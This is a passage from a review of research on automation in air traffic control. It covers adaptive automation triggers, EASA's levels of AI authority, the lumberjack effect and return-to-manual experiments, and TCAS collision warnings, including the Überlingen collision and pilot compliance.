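In de Rooij's first experiment, the division of work was adaptable, meaning controllers could move flights between themselves and the automation as they liked. They used this freedom in very different ways. One controller handed over nearly everything, then took many flights back after about an hour to "test" the automation, possibly out of boredom. In a 1994 study by Vanderhaegen and colleagues that de Rooij cites, some controllers delegated flights when they were busy, while others gave the machine every second aircraft. Deciding what to delegate takes work, and controllers have to do it when they have the least time.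 People may also keep the interesting tasks even when the machine would do them better.

Adaptive automation makes that decision for the controller but needs a reliable sign of when to step in. In a trial with professional controllers, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019) used electrodes to record brain activity and a device to track eye movements. Every five minutes, the system used these measurements to choose between a lower and a higher level of automation. De Rooij reports that controllers performed better and were more satisfied, but that the level was often too high or too low because there were only two. Aricò and colleagues (2016) also used mental workload as the trigger. IJtsma and colleagues (2022) proposed watching for changes in the quality of the operator's decisions instead.

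In the five minutes between checks, an aircraft at 480 knots covers 40 nautical miles, and an overload that starts just after one check could be over before the next. Checking more often would help, but the division of work might then keep changing and leave the controller unsure who was responsible for what. Pilots have had this problem with cockpit automation, and it gets worse as the number of levels of automation grows. De Rooij concludes that nobody has yet found a reliable way to decide when the level should change in air traffic control.

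Kaber and colleagues (2005), cited by de Rooij, found that adaptive automation works best for gathering information and carrying out actions, and less well for analysis and decisions. A system could therefore take over sending routine frequency changes during a busy spell with little risk. But if it took over resolving conflicts, the controller would later take back aircraft whose plans the system had made.

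The FAA recommends adaptable automation over a fixed level because it keeps the controller actively in charge, and a 2024 study by Rieth and colleagues with 126 controllers supported that view. But controllers who prefer to decide how the work is divided may not divide it well, and de Rooij's experiments didn't measure whether the controllers' choices were better than an algorithm's.

### The "human-AI hybrid" proposal

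*Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, a 2024 proposal by Pham, Ali and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, goes further and would do away with fixed roles. They use "team" to mean a person and an AI working as separate partners with mostly settled jobs. In what they call a hybrid, the two form a single unit, learn from each other, and keep changing how they divide the work.

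To help resolve conflicts, the software would offer advice based on each controller's past decisions, as in MAHALO, and show the consequences of different manoeuvres on request. It might also monitor the controller's eyes or voice for signs of stress, take over more tasks when stress was high, and hand some back when attention drifted.

Pham and colleagues write that a hybrid "promises to outperform" people or AI working independently, which would be complementarity, but they present no experiment that tests this. The measured results they cite cover only software that imitates controllers' solutions and offers them as advice. Controllers generally preferred advice that matched their own style, though they also liked versions that gave up some of the match for a more efficient path. Both findings concern what controllers will accept, and neither involved roles that shifted during the work.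 *Human-AI hybrids in safety-critical systems*, a later review by the same group (Ali, Thinh and colleagues, 2025), also describes the use of such hybrids in air traffic management as limited so far.

Parts of the proposal are inconsistent with each other or with other evidence. The definition reserves final decisions for the human, yet Pham and colleagues suggest that some controllers might let the AI carry out certain resolutions by itself. They also want separate models of workload and traffic complexity for each controller, but de Rooij found that controllers agreed enough about which flights are simple or complex that personal tuning may be unnecessary. Controllers' solutions to the same conflict also varied a good deal in Westin's experiments, so the software might learn noise.

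Continuous learning raises the hardest problem, because controllers would have to keep relearning what to expect from the software. De Rooij argues that a single fixed sorting rule would be more predictable for controllers and easier to certify. Pham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for explanations, independent monitoring and a way to return to manual methods.

### How EASA classifies the division of work

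The European regulator, EASA, uses a scale based on what the AI has authority to do and how closely a person oversees it. EASA (2026) set out the current version in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not EASA's own rulings:

| EASA level | Authority and oversight | Example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting old traffic records |
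| 1: assistance | AI supports a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides | Resolution advice that the controller must approve |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically while a person oversees it | Software that controls some of the flights in a controller's sector |
| 3: advanced automation | AI operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Software that runs a sector at night with nobody watching |

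Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 gives the AI authority to act without waiting for approval. Moving to Level 3 mainly changes oversight, since the human user may be present only remotely, or not at all (EASA, 2026). EASA used the term "human-AI teaming" for its Level 2 guidance (EASA, 2024), so what it calls a "team" includes a machine that makes decisions.

The same product can move between levels. ARGOS would probably count as Level 1 while it only suggested plans, and as Level 2 once it controlled its own flights under a controller's supervision. Adaptive automation could switch between the two levels several times an hour, so its developers would have to show that the controller's role was workable at both levels and during the switch.

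These levels aren't yet binding rules for air traffic control. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA published its draft guidance on Level 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August.

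A higher level of automation doesn't imply better performance, but EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough either. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For a controller who shares a sector with software, that role includes noticing a mixed conflict among aircraft that have needed no attention for an hour.

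## Taking over when the automation fails

Noticing such a conflict is the start of a return to manual, in which a person takes over a task that the automation has failed to do. The person can miss the failure, or catch it with little time left to act. In many experiments, people who have been supervising automation do worse at this than people who have been doing the task themselves. Researchers disagree about whether this disadvantage grows as the machine does more of the work, and whether it affects experts in real control rooms.

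### The lumberjack effect

One influential answer is the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it as a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails, because people have lost track of the situation.

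Linda Onnasch led a meta-analysis of this trade-off in 2014. It pooled 18 experiments from air traffic control, drone control, process control and other fields, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of them reported effect sizes, so the researchers instead ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by results. They counted two results as tied if the difference between them could be due to chance. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and −1 if one reverses the other.

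| As automation increased | Average tau | Experiments that agree | No clear link | Experiments that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance improved | 0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Reported workload fell | −0.24 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Awareness of the situation got worse | −0.29 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Performance after a failure got worse | −0.34 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The benefit to routine work is well supported. The other three results are weaker, and the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Tau also measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. An experiment too small to detect a loss counts as finding no loss.

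The meta-analysis has influenced design most through its further claim that the harm is greatest when automation moves from analysing information to choosing what to do. Six experiments crossed this line, but only two of them measured performance after a failure, with an average tau of −0.90. Both came from the same three researchers in Berlin, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis, so they are a thin basis for a rule about where automation should stop. One of the two is in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

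Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment used experienced controllers and contributed a tau of zero on every measure.

### A test with nuclear plant operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. Software guided the crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, which they carried out either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the problem no worse than the others, and they scored better on a questionnaire about awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that "the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

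Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model, because the valve failed while the software kept working. A controller can face both kinds of problem. If a pilot who has been cleared to climb stays level, the software is still working, as it was in the nuclear experiment, and may even flag the error, so more automation ought to help. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the software itself, such as when it misses a conflict and nothing on the screen draws the controller's attention to it.

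The reply also objected to the measurements. The questionnaire asked operators which readings were important, and someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during failures. Only eight crews worked in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted this because performance had not suffered.

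These objections weaken the nuclear result as evidence against the lumberjack effect, but they aren't evidence that the effect occurs among experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that its relevance to real workplaces is an open question. In an earlier article, Jamieson and Skraaning argued more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so pooled laboratory results may not predict how people perform in the complex ones.

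### Six failures in 90 minutes

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off on simulated air traffic. They gave 204 students at the University of Western Australia one of two aids, with 102 in each group. The students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them on, and watched for pairs of aircraft that would lose separation.

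The highlighting aid coloured every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same level, including pairs that would pass safely, and the student decided which pairs to separate. The resolving aid found and separated conflicting pairs itself. As soon as the student accepted the second aircraft of a pair, the aid sent one of the two up 1,000 feet and logged the change.

Each student worked three half-hour sessions, with about eight aircraft in the sector at a time. The researchers programmed both aids to miss the same six of the 30 conflicts, so each aid was 80% reliable. The highlighting aid left those pairs of aircraft uncoloured, and the resolving aid left them on course for each other. To fix a missed conflict, the student clicked on both aircraft, and the simulator made one climb.

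The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of failures they caught, but students with the resolving aid took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the ones they did catch. In that time an airliner at 480 knots flies 1.6 miles, about a third of the separation minimum. Controllers in the blank-screen experiment also acted more slowly after software had done the detecting.

Students trusted the resolving aid much more than the highlighting aid, by almost a standard deviation. They also reported slightly less workload and less engagement when using it, though both differences could be due to chance. Students with the highlighting aid raised more false alarms, probably because it also coloured pairs of aircraft that would narrowly miss each other.

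The results therefore support the lumberjack effect for speed but not for accuracy. They don't show whether either aid was better than no aid, because every student had one.

### Workload, fatigue and trust before a failure

The simulation paused every three minutes so students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the aid and engagement from 1 to 10. Each failure came two to four minutes after one of these pauses. Griffiths and colleagues averaged the last two ratings before each failure and tested whether these averages predicted how well the student handled the failure.

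The clearest results came from comparing students with their own averages. A student whose workload was one point above their usual level had 1.75 times lower odds of catching the failure. The last column below applies each effect to an imaginary student who would otherwise catch 75% of failures:

| One point above the student's own average | Change in the odds of catching a failure | Share caught, starting from 75% |
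|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times lower | 63% |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times lower | 68% |
| Trust in the aid | 1.36 times higher | 80% |

Students with higher average fatigue ratings than the others also caught fewer failures, and their odds of catching one were 1.13 times lower for each extra point of fatigue. None of these ratings predicted how quickly students acted, and engagement predicted neither speed nor accuracy. Workload and fatigue tended to rise together, and the researchers analysed each rating separately, so the effects can't be added together.

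The effects of workload, fatigue, trust and engagement seemed to differ between the aids when the researchers analysed each aid separately. These differences may not be real, because a model that allowed the effects to differ fitted the data no better than one that didn't. With the highlighting aid, a one-point rise in workload halved the odds of catching a failure and slowed the response by 5.76 seconds. Fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.71, and trust raised them by a factor of 1.54. With the resolving aid, a rise in workload lowered the odds by a factor of 1.51, while fatigue and trust had no detectable effect. Students using the resolving aid also responded 3.39 seconds faster for each one-point rise in engagement.

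The 2025 finding that a rise in trust went with better performance fits poorly with the group's own earlier work. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022) reported a similar experiment in which 102 people used the same resolving aid. A rise in trust slowed people's response to failures unless their trust was generally low. Among people with high trust, each extra point slowed the response by 9.79 seconds.

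This is only a partial reversal. The earlier effect was on speed with the resolving aid, and it disappeared when the group repeated the test. The new effect is on the share of failures caught and appears mainly with the highlighting aid. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better sense of when the aid will make a mistake, which would help a person catch one. The 2025 students also reported more workload and fatigue than the earlier group, which might explain why workload mattered this time but not before.

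The inconsistency makes trust a difficult trigger for adaptive automation. The 2022 results gave some support for handing work back to controllers whenever their trust rose, but the 2025 results gave none. Workload is also a difficult trigger, because software that takes over more tasks when a controller is busy does so just when the controller seems least likely to catch its mistakes. The lighter workload might make up for this, but Griffiths and colleagues did not test that, since they only observed changes in workload and did not create them.

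### One unexpected failure

Six failures in 90 minutes is one every 15 minutes. If a controller's sector had ten conflicts an hour and the software handled 99.9% of them correctly, the controller would see a failure about once in 100 hours. To come closer to how rare such failures would be, some researchers let the automation fail only once per participant.

*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) describes a flight simulation in which people steered, managed fuel and watched engine readings. People who had all three tasks were worse at noticing a single failure of the automation than at noticing engine faults under manual control. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Detection therefore got worse within half an hour, a fraction of a controller's shift.

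Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, tested whether a warning helps people catch a failure. Participants controlled simulated air traffic with or without software that detected and resolved conflicts, and the researchers told those with the software how reliable to expect it to be. Participants were better at catching the single failure if it happened when they expected lower reliability. They trusted the software more as the session went on without failures. The software reduced their workload, but they did not do their other tasks better, and they felt less engaged.

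The same laboratory then compared failures of highlighting and resolving aids. In Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, 192 people had one aid or both, and again something failed only once. The table compares each group's miss rate with that of people who had only a resolving aid:

| Aids provided | What failed | Miss rate compared with resolving aid only |
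|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Both | Resolving | 8 points lower |

People with both aids also noticed a failure of the resolving aid 23.6 seconds sooner if the highlighting still worked. The coloured pair showed them where to look. When the highlighting failed too, they apparently took the missing colour to mean there was nothing to look for.

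The top row contradicts the lumberjack effect, because people with less automation missed far more failures. It also differs from the result with six failures, in which the two aids led to similar accuracy. Perhaps students who met a failure every 15 minutes learned to check uncoloured aircraft, while people who met only one had no reason to. If so, an experiment with frequent failures would make a highlighting aid look safer than it is. Conflict probes in service work much like highlighting aids, so controllers who rely on them to direct their attention may also miss rare failures.

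### Four levels of automation

An earlier experiment also found trouble at a fairly low degree of automation. Sethumadhavan (2009), in *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance*, compared four kinds of help, one for each stage of a task from gathering information to acting. The 72 participants had learned to use a simple simulator for the study. Wood (2009), in *Less automation better for controllers*, describes what each group had:

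| Stage automated | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Coloured aircraft by altitude |
| Analysing it | Highlighted possible collisions |
| Choosing an action | Recommended a way to avoid them |
| Acting | Resolved them by itself |

Sethumadhavan froze the simulation at random moments and asked participants to reconstruct the traffic from memory, including each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and destination. People who had only the colours remembered far more than the other three groups. When the automation failed, they were also quicker to detect an approaching collision. Sethumadhavan concludes in the dissertation, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, that the slower groups took longer because they knew less about the aircraft's altitudes and destinations.

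Sethumadhavan expected that experiencing one failure would make people more careful, so participants did another session in which the automation failed again. The groups with more automation were still less aware of the traffic and slower to detect the problem.

In this experiment the drop came between colouring altitudes and highlighting collisions, which is earlier than in Onnasch's meta-analysis, where it came between analysis and choice. The meta-analysis used Sethumadhavan's figures for awareness but not those for recovery, so the recovery times are additional evidence. A simple explanation is that people with coloured altitudes had been looking for collisions all along, so when the colours failed, they had the same job to do but it was harder.

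### Controllers with malfunctioning tools

In a study at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse, professional controllers worked with faulty tools. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from 17 of the 20 controllers who took part. The study's ethics approval has a 2017 number, so the tools may be older than the publication date suggests.

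The simulation ran for 24 minutes, with more than 15 aircraft in the sector and up to three conflicts to solve at once. For the first eight minutes, controllers had a full set of tools, including software that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds. For the next eight, they had only the equipment in everyday use. The extra tools then came back with faults. The software marked some conflicts as being handled but did nothing about them, and the conflict detection tool displayed predictions that made no sense.

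Performance did not differ significantly between the three periods, whether the controllers or an expert observer rated it. The researchers also identified each controller's worst moment. Only 16% of these came during the malfunctions, compared with 42% in each of the other periods.

The study was a weak test of recovery, despite its reassuring result. Every controller went through the periods in the same order, so when the faults began they had just spent eight minutes working without the extra tools and had probably built up a good picture of the traffic. The main performance score also did not measure separation. It divided the expert's rating by the controller's own rating, then adjusted the result for how fast the controller answered a pop-up question. If an expert rated two equally quick controllers 4 out of 5, the one who rated themselves 2 would score twice as high as the one who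 rated themselves 4. Borghini and colleagues mainly wanted to measure controllers' mental state from brain activity, and did not report how many of the mishandled conflicts the controllers caught.

### How good the automation has to be

Poor recovery does not by itself make automation a bad choice, because a person who seldom has to recover can afford to do it badly. Let R be the share of conflicts that the automation handles correctly, and r the share of its failures that the controller catches. The team then misses

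(1 − R)(1 − r)

of all conflicts. If a controller working without the automation misses a share m, the team does better than the controller alone when

R > 1 − m / (1 − r)

As an illustration, suppose that the controller catches 60% of the automation's failures and would miss 3% of conflicts when working alone. The threshold is 1 − 0.03/0.40, or 92.5%. The same invented figures give these results at other levels of reliability:

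| Handled correctly by automation | Missed by automation alone | Missed by the team | Failures the controller must catch to match working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 8% | 85% |
| 90% | 10% | 4% | 70% |
| 92.5% | 7.5% | 3% | 60% |
| 95% | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.4% | None |

Above 92.5%, the team beats both the controller and the automation, which is called complementarity. The comparison with the automation favors the team, though, because the formula assumes that controllers never interfere with a conflict the software has handled correctly. The formula also counts a failure caught with seconds to spare the same as one caught early. And the software may fail mostly on the hardest conflicts, where the controller would catch fewer failures.

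Two changes that often come together have different effects in the formula. Making the software more reliable, from 95% to 99%, reduces the team's misses from 2% to at most 1%, even if the controller stops catching anything. Giving the software more of the work at the same reliability is riskier. For example, an aid that resolves conflicts might replace the highlighting aid and also be right 95% of the time. If controllers then catch 40% of its failures instead of 60%, the team's misses rise from 2% to 3%, and it no longer does better than the unaided controller. The lumberjack effect is a warning about this second kind of change, and an aviation authority would need to estimate r from its own controllers to know how much the warning matters.

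### From students to control rooms

Catch rates are hard to estimate when the automation fails only once, because each participant provides a single result, caught or missed. Measuring a catch rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 92 people. Sixteen people would give a margin of 24 points either way. Few centres can spare 92 controllers for an experiment, which helps explain why researchers so often use students or stage several failures per person.

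Controllers could recover better or worse than the students in these experiments. They have years of practice at finding conflicts, so they should do better than someone who learned the task that morning. But their skill may fade after years of leaving the work to software, and an hour or two in a laboratory can't measure that effect, especially in students, who have little manual skill to lose.

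The simulators also made recovery easier than it would be on duty. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, aircraft held their speed and level, and a single 1,000-foot climb fixed any conflict. A controller would have to choose a manoeuvre that suited the other traffic and get the pilot to carry it out. An aid that delays noticing the problem by 12 seconds might cause a longer delay when the solution also takes thought. But controllers can protect themselves in ways the students could not, such as refusing extra traffic when busy.

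### What practice might achieve

The little evidence available on whether practice at the manual task helps is discouraging. Before the main experiment, the 204 students spent an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft by eye, which the participants in the group's 2022 experiment had not done. With the same resolving aid, the students and the earlier participants caught failures about equally often and equally fast. The comparison is loose because the students were also more tired.

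Experiencing failure did not solve the problem in Sethumadhavan's experiment either, but knowing when to expect failure helped in the 2023 experiment by Bowden and colleagues. This suggests that controllers might gain more from learning where a tool is weak, such as with climbing aircraft or in storms, than from a general reminder that it can fail. Such a briefing is possible only if the developers know these weaknesses.

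None of these studies tested refresher training, in which working controllers regularly handle traffic without their tools, and no published experiment seems to have measured its effect on recovery from a failure. Recommendations therefore rest on judgement. Barshi (2024), who studies skilled performance at NASA, argues in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that controllers need to understand the logic of their systems and maintain "proper paranoia", a constant readiness for even very reliable automation to misbehave. Barshi considers this second best to designing machines that show their current state and what they are about to do. Constant suspicion is hard to keep up, as people in the 2023 experiment came to trust their software more within a single session simply because nothing had gone wrong yet.

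## Last-minute collision warnings and who obeys them

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues instructions to climb or descend in the last minute before a possible collision. Pilots must obey these instructions even if the controller has just told them to do the opposite. In most other parts of air traffic control, a person can overrule the software.

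### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS works independently of the ground. The FAA's 2011 introduction to the system explains that it sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their height. From successive replies, TCAS works out how far away each aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing. It then estimates the time to closest approach:

time = distance / closing speed

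A similar calculation, height difference divided by vertical closing speed, gives the time until the two aircraft are at the same height.

If the two airliners in the worked example were going to reach the crossing at the same moment, they would be closing at 679 knots. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a "traffic advisory" when 48 seconds remain, which here means about 9 miles apart. This only prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, or 6.6 miles, it issues a "resolution advisory", which is an order despite its name. At that point the aircraft would still be about eight seconds from losing separation.

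A warning based on time alone would miss two aircraft that drift together slowly, so TCAS also uses fixed distance limits. At these heights, the limits for an order are 1.1 miles and 700 feet vertically.

To choose a direction, TCAS simulates both a climb and a descent. Both simulations assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. TCAS generally picks the direction that leaves more height between the aircraft, but it avoids sending one through the other's level if the opposite direction gives enough separation (600 feet at these heights). In the example, a pilot who responded as assumed would climb or descend about 700 feet before the closest approach.

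If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio. The first to detect the threat chooses a direction and sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the computer with the higher transponder address switches. Two pilots who followed these instructions would end up about 1,400 feet apart, but they would gain no vertical separation if both descended at the same rate.

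### The collision at Überlingen

That happened over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers were both cruising at 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
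|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's crew begins to descend |
| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out the order to climb, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
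| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

Either the controller or TCAS, acting alone, could have prevented the collision. EUROCONTROL's simulations for the investigation showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. BFU also concluded that the controller's late instruction would have worked if TCAS had not intervened. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so the Boeing would have passed well above it if the Boeing had stayed level. TCAS told the Boeing to descend because it was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, a difference that would hardly matter to a controller.

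The controller could not know which instructions TCAS had issued, because no automatic link sent them to the ground. After seeing the Tupolev start to descend, he turned to a delayed flight into another airport, which he was handling on a second screen and frequency. His colleague was resting, which management had tolerated on night shifts for years.

TCAS could reverse its orders when a crew did the opposite, but the version on board first required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Two aircraft descending together did not meet that condition. Engineers had already developed a change that, in EUROCONTROL's simulation, would have reversed the orders in time to avoid the collision, provided the Boeing's crew followed the new order. The FAA dates the revised standard, version 7.1, to June 2008.

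### The rule and the reason for it

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their flight manual ranked air traffic control instructions, along with looking out of the window, above TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order, but mainly in a technical annex, and its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement".

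In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. ICAO now requires this unless the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, according to the flight-operations group OPSGROUP. A controller who hears that a pilot is following a TCAS order must not try to change the aircraft's path. That part of the rule existed before the collision, but it applied only if the controller heard the pilot's report.

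TCAS reaches only level 4 on the National Research Council's ten-level scale of automation, because it offers one option and a person carries it out. The pilot's duty to obey TCAS removes most of the pilot's choice but doesn't give the system any more control over the aircraft.

There are two good reasons for such a strict rule, and the first is time. Zurich's radar screens refreshed every 12 seconds, and the controller's first instruction took almost eight seconds to say. If a threat appeared midway between two refreshes, even a controller who recognised it instantly would need 14 seconds to finish the instruction, and the pilot might need five more to respond. That would leave only 16 of the 35 seconds, enough to move an aircraft about 360 feet, half of what TCAS could achieve.

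The second is coordination, because a pilot ordered to climb can't see that the other aircraft has been ordered to descend. A pilot who overrules TCAS after looking at the traffic may therefore choose a direction that would have been safe only if the other aircraft had stayed level. In BFU's view, the pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS has.

### Orders that are wrong, unnecessary or impossible to fly

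TCAS can still be wrong. It depends on the height the other aircraft reports, and it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The other aircraft may also manoeuvre in a way that makes the order ineffective. The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would cause some near-collisions, but that the total number of near-collisions would be less than a tenth of the number without it.

Unnecessary orders are much more common. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and will level off at 33,000 feet, 1,000 feet below another. At 32,500 feet it is 30 seconds from the other aircraft's height, so TCAS may issue an order if the two are also converging horizontally. The pilot knows the climb is about to end, but TCAS does not take the clearance into account. The order is usually to level off, so obeying it causes little disruption.

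TCAS can withhold some orders that would be impossible or dangerous to fly. Aircraft near their maximum height may be unable to climb at the required rate, so airlines can have TCAS configured to leave out climb orders in those conditions. TCAS does not order a descent below about 1,100 feet above the ground, and it stops issuing any orders below about 1,000 feet. It also mutes its voice alerts while a ground-proximity or windshear warning is sounding. These limits cover many of the cases in which a pilot would have good reason to refuse an order, but they can't cover every mountain or engine failure, so the rule still has an exception.

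### How often pilots obey

In practice, pilots comply much less often than the rule suggests. In a study for EUROCONTROL, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,176 initial orders that lasted at least eight seconds, and could score all but 144 of them for compliance.

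They scored the pilots in two ways. The first compared each aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed target. The second gave pilots five seconds to react and allowed for how quickly an airliner can change its vertical speed:

| Method | Followed correctly | Response too weak | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, after 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Fixed target, after 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | 28% |
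| Allowing for reaction time, after 8 seconds | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Allowing for reaction time, after 12 seconds | 54% | 28% | 18% |

The most alarming figure is in the top row, where "other responses" includes the 34% of pilots who apparently flew the wrong way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international pilots' and controllers' federations (IFALPA and IFATCA), repeats this figure, but the method probably exaggerates it. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute when the order to level off comes, a pilot who reacts exactly as TCAS assumes will still be climbing at about 1,050 feet a minute eight seconds later. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that measuring against a fixed target classes too many responses as opposite.

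By the second method, which is fairer to pilots, only a little over half obeyed properly. Compliance was worst for orders to climb or descend, which no more than a third of pilots followed correctly by either method. Most failures were weak responses, and only about 5% were in the opposite direction by the second method. Airline pilots did better than business, cargo and military pilots. Compliance was also poor at high altitude, where it is harder for pilots to see the other aircraft and judge for themselves. Some people say pilots fail to comply because they can do this at low altitude, but the researchers did not study the pilots' reasons.

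A simple model gives an idea of what disobedience costs. Suppose that an obeyed order leaves 10% of the original risk of a near-collision, roughly the FAA's upper figure, and that an ignored order leaves all of it. If pilots obey a share c of orders, the remaining risk is 1 − 0.9c:

| Orders obeyed | Near-collisions remaining, compared with no TCAS |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 55% | 51% |
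| 38% | 66% |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because weak responses still help. If a weak response gives half the benefit of a full one, the 55% who obeyed and the 31% who responded weakly would lower the remaining risk to about 37%. Opposite responses would raise it again. The other aircraft often can't compensate when a pilot disobeys, because in 84% of the European encounters only one of the two aircraft received an order.

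TCAS's designers have changed its orders to suit how pilots behave. Pilots failed to follow most orders that reversed their direction, such as an order to climb when they were descending. Since version 7.0, when two aircraft with TCAS approach each other's levels from above and below, the system generally tells them first to level off or slow their climb or descent. Some pilots then misunderstood "Adjust vertical speed" and climbed or descended faster, so the designers replaced it with "Level off" in version 7.1.

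Training also seems to help. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that a training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Pilots complied fully in 68% of experimental runs, although on average they complied for 96.6% of the time an order lasted. But training covers rarer orders, such as climbing through the other aircraft's level, only about 30% of the time, according to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a survey of pilots.

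### Letting the autopilot obey

Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre could avoid late or weak responses by pilots. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and to the flight director, the display that shows pilots how to steer. According to a news report, *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, the company equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the climb or descent without pilot action, partly because it feared crews would react too slowly or incorrectly.

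Removing the five-second reaction time would add about 125 feet of vertical movement at 1,500 feet a minute. Preventing responses that are too weak or in the wrong direction would probably matter more. But there seems to be no published comparison of near-collisions, or even of compliance in service, between aircraft with and without the function.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Pritchett and Fleming tested "Auto RA", apparently a form of automatic execution. It increased the share of runs with full compliance, but pilots complied for much less of the time when ordered to climb through the other aircraft's level. One guess is that they took over when the aircraft started to climb towards the traffic.

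Automatic execution also works only while the autopilot is on. The Tupolev's crew switched off the part of the autopilot that controlled climb and descent so they could follow the controller's instruction, just as TCAS ordered them to climb. TCAS may also be off. In two weeks of European data covering 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,715 with TCAS not operating for more than five minutes. Another 696 had it in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no orders, probably by mistake in most cases. The crew may not notice the mistake because traffic still appears on the display in that mode.

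### The controller's own alert

Controllers have no duty to obey conflict alert, their own last-minute collision warning. It doesn't recommend a manoeuvre, and its warnings are often false, partly because real conflicts are so rare among the pairs of aircraft it checks. Controllers may learn to ignore true alerts after seeing many false ones, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar records of 497 alerts from five American facilities. For each alert, they checked whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course or altitude afterwards, how long that took and whether the pair lost separation. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. Controllers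 had often acted before the alert came.

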